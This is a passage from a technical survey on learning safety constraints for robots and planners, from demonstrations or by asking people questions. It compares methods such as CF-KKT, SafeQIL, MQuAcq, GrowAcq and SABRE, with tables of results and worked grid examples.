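The first kind comes from the Karush–Kuhn–Tucker (KKT) conditions, a set of equations that an optimal trajectory normally satisfies. If a small change to the expert's action would increase the reward, something must prevent that change. The equations balance the gradient of the reward against the gradients of the constraint and of the robot's dynamics, each scaled by its own multiplier. The constraint's multiplier can be positive only where the expert is at the constraint's boundary. CF-KKT trains the network to satisfy a simplified version of these conditions one step at a time, because the version for whole trajectories made training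 unstable.

The second kind is a neural version of Chou and colleagues' argument from better trajectories. CF-KKT first learns the robot's dynamics from the demonstrations. It then takes 24 consecutive demonstrated steps, makes 64 randomly altered copies of the actions and predicts where each copy would lead. It keeps the copies that would earn more reward than the expert's actions, counting an estimate of later reward. If the expert is optimal and the predictions and the estimate are exact, every copy it keeps must break the constraint at some point. CF-KKT trains the network to give these copies a high average cost.

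The proof does not fully justify this average. A trajectory may break the constraint at only one step out of 24, and a high average cost then also counts against permitted states. Zhang, Chou and Chiu defend the choice on practical grounds, because a large share of the states on the selected trajectories were forbidden when checked against the true constraints.

One test of constraint recovery used four two-dimensional mazes, with about 30,000 steps of safe demonstrations per maze. The score was the overlap between the learned and true forbidden areas, divided by their combined area. CF-KKT averaged 0.707, compared with 0.425 for ICSDICE, an earlier method for recorded data, and 0.379 for an adapted imitation method. If the learned and true areas were equal in size, these scores would mean that about 83, 60 and 55 per cent of each area overlapped the other. The other two methods also had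 7,000 extra steps of data that could include violations.

These scores can't show whether the networks forbid too much, which was the main error in Liu and colleagues' grids. For every method, the test counted the 15 per cent of positions with the highest learned cost as forbidden. Because this fixes the size of the forbidden area in advance, the score depends only on whether the network ranks positions correctly.

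Tests on five simulated robots measured only how the robots behaved. CF-KKT learned each constraint from 50 demonstrations, or about 50,000 steps, and its policies had 35 to 97 per cent fewer violations than those from ICSDICE. The average number of violating steps per thousand fell from 87.5 with ICSDICE to 2.8 with CF-KKT for Ant with a speed limit, and from 83.0 to 54.3 for HalfCheetah. CF-KKT's policies earned more reward on two robots, but on the other three the gain in safety came with some loss of reward. All the methods also trained their final policies on 200,000 steps of other recorded behaviour, some of it unsafe, after removing steps that the learned constraint forbade.

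All the networks had two layers of 256 units. Zhang, Chou and Chiu also tested a far smaller class, in which only one number was unknown. From a single HalfCheetah demonstration, they estimated the position limit as $-2.98$; the true value was $-3$. For Ant, they estimated $-2.05$ instead of $-3$, and they link this error to demonstrations that were further from optimal. A small class greatly reduces the data needed, but it doesn't correct a wrong assumption about how optimal the expert is.

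### When more demonstrations make things worse

Papadopoulos and Vouros's algorithm, SafeQIL, does not learn a constraint. In states unlike the demonstrated ones, the algorithm penalises the agent and discourages it from assigning any action a higher value than a matched action from the demonstrations. The agent can still learn to return to familiar states, but SafeQIL produces no forbidden set to compare with the true one or to use on another robot.

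Each of the four simulated tasks had 40 recorded human demonstrations, none of which contained a violation. The table shows the average cost and reward per episode, where a higher cost means more violations.

| Task | Cost if the agent ignores safety | Cost with SafeQIL | Cost with VICRL | Reward with SafeQIL | Human reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reaching a goal | 49.2 | 34.2 | 63.0 | 5.3 | 11.4 |
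| Circling within a boundary | 392.2 | 29.3 | 5.5 | 27.1 | 24.3 |
| Pressing buttons | 299.3 | 70.1 | 34.7 | −3.8 | 14.1 |
| Pushing a box | 245.4 | 57.2 | 55.8 | −0.6 | 7.5 |

SafeQIL reduced the cost on every task but didn't match the humans, whose cost was zero. VICRL was at least as safe as SafeQIL on the last three tasks, but its rewards for pressing buttons and pushing a box were far lower, at $-14.1$ and $-9.1$. On the goal task, VICRL was less safe than an agent that ignored safety.

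Papadopoulos and Vouros then repeated two of the tasks with two, four and eight times as many demonstrations. Results generally got worse for nearly all the algorithms, including SafeQIL and VICRL. With 320 demonstrations, SafeQIL's results on the goal task varied so much between runs that its cost at one standard deviation above the average was slightly higher than that of the agent that ignored safety. The imitation method they tested recovered somewhat with the most demonstrations.

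They hypothesize that the extra demonstrations came from later sessions, after the demonstrator's habits had changed. If so, the same situation appeared in the data with different actions, and a network that models one consistent way of behaving had to fit conflicting examples.

This is the opposite of what the elimination argument predicts. If every demonstration is safe, a new route around an obstacle can only rule out false constraints, so a varied expert should be more informative than a repetitive one. This benefit depends on treating demonstrations as examples of what is permitted. A method that also fits how often the expert takes each action may treat this variety as noise, and more varied data can make its answer less stable.

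## How much does it save to ask questions instead of watching demonstrations?

About ten answers can replace thousands of demonstrations, but only if the learner can ask the right kind of question. Demonstrations show whatever the expert happened to do, and after a while they mostly repeat what the learner already knows. A learner that can ask questions chooses what to find out next. It can also be told that something is forbidden, which an expert who obeys the constraint never demonstrates.

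### Halving the class

A yes/no question has two possible answers, so $q$ answers can distinguish at most $2^q$ candidates. In the worst case, identifying one of $|F|$ candidates therefore takes at least $\log_2|F|$ answers, rounded up. A learner reaches this limit if it can always find a question that splits the remaining candidates in half. The three grid classes would then need 7, 17 and 81 answers.

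A learner can rule out about half the possible speed caps with each question. For example, if the cap could be anything up to 100 km/h, asking whether 50 is allowed removes about half the list whatever the answer. Finding the right cap in the earlier lists of 10, 100 and 1,000 takes 4, 7 and 10 questions, compared with 29, 299 and 2,995 demonstrations. Near-duplicate caps add few questions because the learner can ask about speeds right next to the true cap instead of waiting for a driver to reach them.

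On the grid with exactly one forbidden cell, a learner that can ask only about single cells can't halve the candidates with each question. Each "no" removes one candidate, so finding the forbidden cell can take 80 questions, and takes 41 on average if every cell is equally likely to be forbidden. If the learner can ask whether any cell in a group is forbidden, it can rule out about half the candidates with each question and find the cell in at most seven.

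| Candidate class | Ideal halving | Single-cell questions, worst case | Group questions, worst case |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exactly one forbidden cell | 7 | 80 | 7 |
| At most three forbidden cells | 17 | 81 | 24 |
| Any set of forbidden cells | 81 | 81 | 81 |

The figure of 24 comes from a procedure in which the learner asks whether any remaining cell is forbidden and, if so, finds one by repeatedly halving the set of cells to search. The learner does this up to three times.

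Identifying the right constraint with single-cell questions takes only one more answer for the class of all sets than for the class with 81 members. Exactly half of all sets forbid any given cell, so a single-cell question halves the class of all sets, but it splits the 81-member class very unevenly.

### Asking about whole solutions

A person who checks a draft timetable and says whether it would work is answering a group question. Constraint acquisition uses such answers to build a formal model for a user who knows the rules but can't write them in the required form. The program starts with a list of possible rules, and the true constraint is some subset of them.

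Tsouros and Stergiou (2020), in *Efficient Multiple Constraint Acquisition*, present a program of this kind called MQuAcq. To adapt one of their examples, suppose eight exams need time slots. Exam 1 can't share a slot with exam 2 or exam 3, and exam 3 can't share with exam 4. There are 28 possible rules, one for each pair of exams. If the program proposes putting exams 4 to 8 in the same slot, the user accepts, which rules out ten of them at once. If it proposes putting exams 1, 2 and 3 together, the user refuses, so at least one of the three possible rules for those exams must be true.

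After a proposal is rejected, MQuAcq leaves out about half of the variables in doubt and asks again, until it finds the ones responsible. The number of questions per rule grows with the logarithm of the number of variables. An earlier program, QuAcq, moved on to a new proposal after finding one rule this way. MQuAcq continues until it has found every true rule that the rejected proposal breaks.

Tsouros and Stergiou kept each problem fixed and lengthened the list of candidate rules by adding more kinds, such as "earlier than" or "more than $y$ slots apart". The problems were exam timetables, Latin squares, sudoku and Golomb rulers (sets of marks whose distances all differ). In all four, the number of questions grew roughly logarithmically with the length of the list. The rules overlap, so each accepted example usually removes several of them. If it removed only one, the number of questions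 would grow much faster.

A counting argument also helps to explain this growth. A list of $n$ rules has $2^n$ subsets, which would take $n$ answers to narrow down by halving. If only $t$ rules are true, though, the number of answers needed to choose among subsets of that size is about

$$\log_2\binom{n}{t} \approx t\log_2\frac{n}{t} + 1.44\,t$$

when $t$ is much smaller than $n$. For a fixed $t$, this grows with the logarithm of $n$. Larger problems usually have more true rules as well, and in Tsouros and Stergiou's tests the number of questions rose in proportion to the number of variables.

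A long list of candidates also takes computing time. Each proposal must obey all the rules learned so far and break at least one that is still in doubt, and finding such a proposal is an NP-complete problem. When QuAcq had nearly finished learning the rules of sudoku, it could take more than half an hour to find a single proposal.

In *Guided Bottom-Up Interactive Constraint Acquisition*, Tsouros, Berden and Guns (2023) reduce the waiting time with GrowAcq, a method that adds variables one at a time and considers only the rules that involve the newest variable. In their largest test, a schedule with 456 start and end times, GrowAcq held at most 4,550 of the 1,037,400 possible rules at once. The table compares GrowAcq with MQuAcq-2, a successor to MQuAcq that works on the full list of rules.

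| Problem | Possible rules | Questions, full list | Questions, GrowAcq | Longest wait, full list | Longest wait, GrowAcq |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jigsaw sudoku | 19,440 | 6,458 | 5,863 | 3.2 seconds | 2.0 seconds |
| Small schedule | 14,160 | 590 | 786 | 5.4 seconds | 0.7 seconds |
| Medium schedule | 542,850 | 5,456 | 7,015 | 92 minutes | 2.8 seconds |
| Large schedule | 1,037,400 | 8,012 | 10,309 | 5.7 hours | 6.9 seconds |

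GrowAcq asks more questions about the schedules because few of the possible rules are true. Most of the work is removing false rules, and a proposal that covers all the variables can remove more of them at once. Sudoku's list of possible rules was only slightly longer than the small schedule's, but Sudoku took about 11 times as many questions because 811 of its rules are true.

The program can also learn which rules are likely. A guided version by Tsouros and colleagues estimates each rule's probability from how often rules of the same kind have turned out to be true. It tests many unlikely rules with one proposal, which the user will probably accept, and tests likely rules almost individually. Guidance reduced the number of sudoku questions from 5,863 to 3,963. If every selection of 811 rules from the list were equally likely and represented a different constraint, even halving the remaining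 candidates with each question would take about 4,860 answers. The guided program can do better because some selections are equivalent and the true rules follow a pattern in which each requires two cells to differ.

A follow-up paper, *Learning to Learn in Interactive Constraint Acquisition* (Tsouros, Berden and Guns, 2023), replaces the simple count with a trained classifier. The classifier can detect patterns, such as rules that link cells in the same row, and guides both the choice of proposals and the search after a refusal. The number of questions fell by up to 72 per cent compared with the best earlier methods.

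All these programs assume correct answers. If a user accepts a bad timetable by mistake, the program permanently deletes every rule that the timetable breaks. Repeating each question helps if the mistakes are independent. Taking the majority of five answers then cuts a 10 per cent error rate to about 0.9 per cent, but requires five times as many answers. Repetition doesn't help if the user misunderstands the question in the same way each time.

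### Asking questions while exploring

A robot in an unfamiliar building can't propose a complete plan because it doesn't yet know where its actions lead. Bennett and colleagues designed SABRE (safe binary-feedback reinforcement learning) for this situation. Between episodes, the robot asks a person which actions are safe.

SABRE keeps every candidate that agrees with all the answers so far. The region of disagreement consists of the states in which these candidates disagree about the safety of at least one action. The algorithm then works as follows:

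1. List the policies that are safe under every surviving candidate, including the known fallback policy.
2. Replace the real reward with a reward for visiting the region of disagreement, and use ordinary reinforcement learning to find the listed policy that visits it most.
3. Follow that policy for a batch of episodes, and ask about the actions in dispute in the states it reaches.
4. Remove the candidates that the answers contradict, and repeat steps 2 and 3 several times.
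5. Update the list of safe policies and start again. After $H$ rounds, where $H$ is the number of steps in an episode, optimise the real reward over the policies now known to be safe.

The algorithm needs $H$ rounds because in each one the robot learns which actions are safe one step further ahead. After the first round it has learned, with small exceptions, which first actions are safe, so it can safely explore the states they lead to.

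SABRE explores specifically to reduce the probability that a safe policy reaches a disputed state. Bennett and colleagues show that, when each step's reward is between 0 and 1, uncertainty about safety reduces the total reward by at most $H$ times that probability. A simpler method would pursue the real reward from the start, asking a question and switching to the fallback whenever it reached a disputed state, but it might rarely visit the states it most needs to ask about.

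Leaving out smaller logarithmic factors, the number of answers it needs is of order

$$A\,H^2\,d_\Pi\,\theta^2\,d\,\ln\frac1\varepsilon\,\ln\frac1\delta,$$

where $\varepsilon$ is the permitted loss of reward and $\delta$ is the probability of losing more.

| Factor | Meaning |
|---|---|
| $A$ | Number of actions, since the robot may ask about each one in a state |
| $H^2$ | One $H$ for the rounds, and apparently one for the steps in each episode |
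| $d_\Pi$ | Number of policies that together visit any set of states at least as often as any single safe policy; at most $S$ if there are $S$ states |
| $d$ | VC dimension of the candidate class; at most $\log_2\lvert F\rvert$ if the class is finite |
| $\theta$ | Disagreement coefficient |

The disagreement coefficient measures how quickly the region of disagreement shrinks as the candidates get closer to the truth. For each $r$, we consider all the candidates that differ from the true constraint with probability at most $r$ on a random state. We then divide the probability that at least two of them disagree on a random state by $r$. The coefficient is the largest value of this ratio over all $r$.

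Suppose the true speed cap is 50 km/h and speeds are uniform between 0 and 100. The caps that are wrong about at most 5 per cent of speeds lie between 45 and 55. They disagree only about speeds in that range, which make up 10 per cent of the total, so the disagreement coefficient is 10/5 = 2. With exactly one forbidden cell, any false candidate differs from the true one on two of the 81 cells, but the candidates together disagree about every cell. If visits are uniform, the coefficient is therefore $1/(2/81) = 40.5$. The higher coefficient reflects the difficulty of single-cell questions, which the VC dimension does not show because it is 1 for both classes.

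The bound's main strength is that it grows slowly as the learner aims for more accuracy. Reducing $\varepsilon$ from 0.1 to 0.001 multiplies the number of answers by about three, but the number of episodes by at least 100. To get this slow growth, the learner seems to need to update the region of disagreement after every answer, but the published pseudocode updates it only after each batch. The robot might therefore have to ask about nearly every state it saw in the first batch, and batch size is proportional to $1/\varepsilon$.

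For small problems the bound is far too loose to be useful. On the 9-by-9 grid with eight-step episodes and a coefficient of 40.5, the bound's non-logarithmic factors multiply to about 68 million, but there are only 648 state-action pairs to ask about. The bound is more relevant when the robot relies on inputs such as camera images, which almost never repeat exactly.

Bennett and colleagues tested SABRE on a small simulated problem with four actions, five steps per episode and 21 hidden states. The candidate constraints were linear rules on safety features. One path gave high rewards but revealed little about safety, while another gave low rewards but revealed more. SABRE explored the low-reward path first, then learned a near-optimal policy within 7,000 episodes. It took no unsafe actions and queried only 0.2 per cent of the state-action pairs it encountered, or about 70 pairs if that total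 includes only actions it took. A standard algorithm that ignored safety earned a similar reward but took many unsafe actions while learning.

More detailed answers could reduce the number of questions further. A linear boundary could lie anywhere between the nearest action labelled safe and the nearest labelled unsafe. If the person instead gave each action a safety score, even a noisy one, the learner could fit a line to the scores and estimate where it crosses zero.

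If the problem isn't realisable, SABRE can stop asking too soon. Suppose the robot assumes that exactly one cell is forbidden when two are. Once it finds one of them, only one candidate remains, so it asks no more questions and may walk into the other.

### When the learner can't choose what to ask

In some problems, what the learner finds out depends on its circumstances. *Online Learning with Unknown Constraints* (Sridharan and Yoo, 2024) studies a learner that faces a new situation in every round, possibly chosen by an adversary. The learner must take a safe action and then receives a noisy reading of the constraint's value for that action only. Its regret is its extra loss compared with the best single action that would have been safe in every round.

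The bound depends on the eluder dimension, which is the length of the longest sequence of cases such that, for each case, two candidates nearly agree on all the earlier cases but differ clearly on that one. For a finite class $F$ of candidates, the eluder dimension is at most $|F|-1$, because in the worst case each observation rules out only one candidate.

| Measure | 1,000 speed caps | One forbidden cell among 81 |
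|---|---|---|
| VC dimension | 1 | 1 |
| Answers needed, one speed or cell at a time | 10 | 80 |
| Disagreement coefficient | 2 | 40.5 |
| Eluder dimension | 999 | 80 |

A learner who chooses which speeds to ask about can identify the right one of 1,000 speed caps with ten questions. If an adversary instead presents one speed from each gap between neighbouring caps, the learner may need all 999, because each speed distinguishes two caps that agree on all the other speeds.

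The part of the regret that comes from estimating the constraint over $T$ rounds is proportional to

$$\min_{\alpha}\Big(\alpha T + \frac{20\,R\,E}{\alpha}\Big) = 2\sqrt{20\,R\,E\,T},$$

where $E$ is the eluder dimension and $R$ is the total squared error in predicting the constraint's values. (The dimension can vary with the accuracy $\alpha$, but here $E$ is a fixed upper limit.) For a finite class, $R$ grows with $\ln|F|$. To bring the average regret per round below a given level, $T$ must grow in proportion to $R\,E$, which can be as large as $|F|\ln|F|$. Many classes do better than this. The class of all sets of grid cells has $2^{81}$ members, but its eluder dimension is only 81. For linear functions of $k$ features, an infinite class, the dimension grows roughly in proportion to $k$.

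The full bound also includes a term for the reward the learner must give up to get information from safe actions. Sridharan and Yoo prove that if the average of this term stays large, no safe learner's average regret can shrink to zero. The grid is an extreme case because if the agent learns only about the cell it enters, and may enter only cells known to be safe, it can never discover that another cell is safe. SABRE avoids this problem because a person can judge an action the robot hasn't tried.

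### Choosing the next demonstration

If an expert can demonstrate a task more easily than answer questions about it, the learner can choose which task the expert demonstrates. Suppose the forbidden cell is in the middle of the top row of the grid and each demonstration crosses one row. If the learner requests each row in turn, it sees the expert detour around the forbidden cell within nine demonstrations. If it picks rows at random, it needs 26 demonstrations for a 95 per cent chance of seeing the detour. The saving is smaller than with direct questions because the learner chooses only the start and the goal.

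The algorithm in *Active Constraint Learning in High Dimensions from Demonstrations* chooses which demonstrations to request using a Gaussian process, a statistical model that estimates an unknown function and the uncertainty at every point. It fits the model to the points where the expert's path touches the constraint boundary, draws several plausible constraints from the model, and finds the most uncertain point on each one's boundary. For each of these points, it picks a start and a goal so that the best path between them should touch the boundary nearby. The expert demonstrates these tasks, and the process repeats.

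The comparison version picked starts and goals at random. Accuracy is the share of sampled points that the learner correctly labelled safe or unsafe.

| Simulated system | Accuracy, chosen tasks | Accuracy, random tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Wheeled robot, first obstacle | 99.96% | 97.88% |
| Wheeled robot, second obstacle | 100% | 99.12% |
| Wheeled robot, third obstacle | 99.56% | 94.92% |
| Drone, hourglass-shaped obstacle | 99.19% | 94.23% |

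For the drone, choosing the tasks rather than setting them at random reduced the error rate from 5.8 to 0.8 per cent. With random tasks, most of the wheeled robot's errors were near the obstacles' edges, where a path is informative only if it passes very close. Choosing tasks helped less in some simpler tests. For a rectangular obstacle, accuracy was 97.6 per cent with chosen tasks and 96.9 per cent with random ones. These tests compare accuracy after the same number of rounds, so they don't show how many random demonstrations would be needed to match the chosen ones.

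### Asking only what affects the plan

A learner that only needs a safe plan can skip many questions. In *Minimax-Regret Querying on Side Effects for Safe Optimality*, Zhang, Durfee and Singh consider a robot that has to turn off a switch but doesn't know which side effects its user would mind. The quickest route would dirty a carpet. The other routes require opening an inner door, and some also require moving one of two boxes. The robot treats every change as forbidden until the user permits it.

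The algorithm finds the best policy for each possible combination of permissions. A feature of the environment is relevant only if at least one of these policies would change it. The carpet, the inner door and the two boxes are relevant, but a third box and another door are not, because no best policy would change them. The two boxes matter only if the robot may open the inner door, so if it may not, there is no need to ask about either box.

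That algorithm looks for improvements to a plan already known to be safe. Zhang, Durfee and Singh (2020), in *Querying to Find a Safe Policy Under Uncertain Safety Constraints*, address the case where the robot has no safe plan yet and must find one, or prove that none exists, with as few questions as possible on average.

In one of their examples, there are two routes to the goal. Both change feature 1, while one also changes feature 2 and the other feature 3. The probability that the user permits a change is 0.5 for feature 1 and 0.6 for each of the others. It might seem best to start with feature 2 or 3, since the user is more likely to say yes, but this takes 2.24 questions on average. Starting with feature 1 takes

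$$1 + 0.5\,(1 + 0.4) = 1.7,$$

because half the time the first answer is a refusal that rules out both routes. Their general method looks for questions that make progress towards either conclusion. In simulations, it asked close to the minimum number of questions with much less computation than an exact search.

The same idea reduces the number of questions on the 9-by-9 grid. If exactly one cell is forbidden and the agent has to walk along the bottom row, it needs to ask about at most the seven cells between the start and the goal, instead of up to 80. It can walk straight to the goal if all seven are allowed, and if one is forbidden, every other cell must be safe, so it can plan a detour. But when all seven are allowed, 72 candidates remain, just as after a demonstration of the same walk, so a new task may require more questions.
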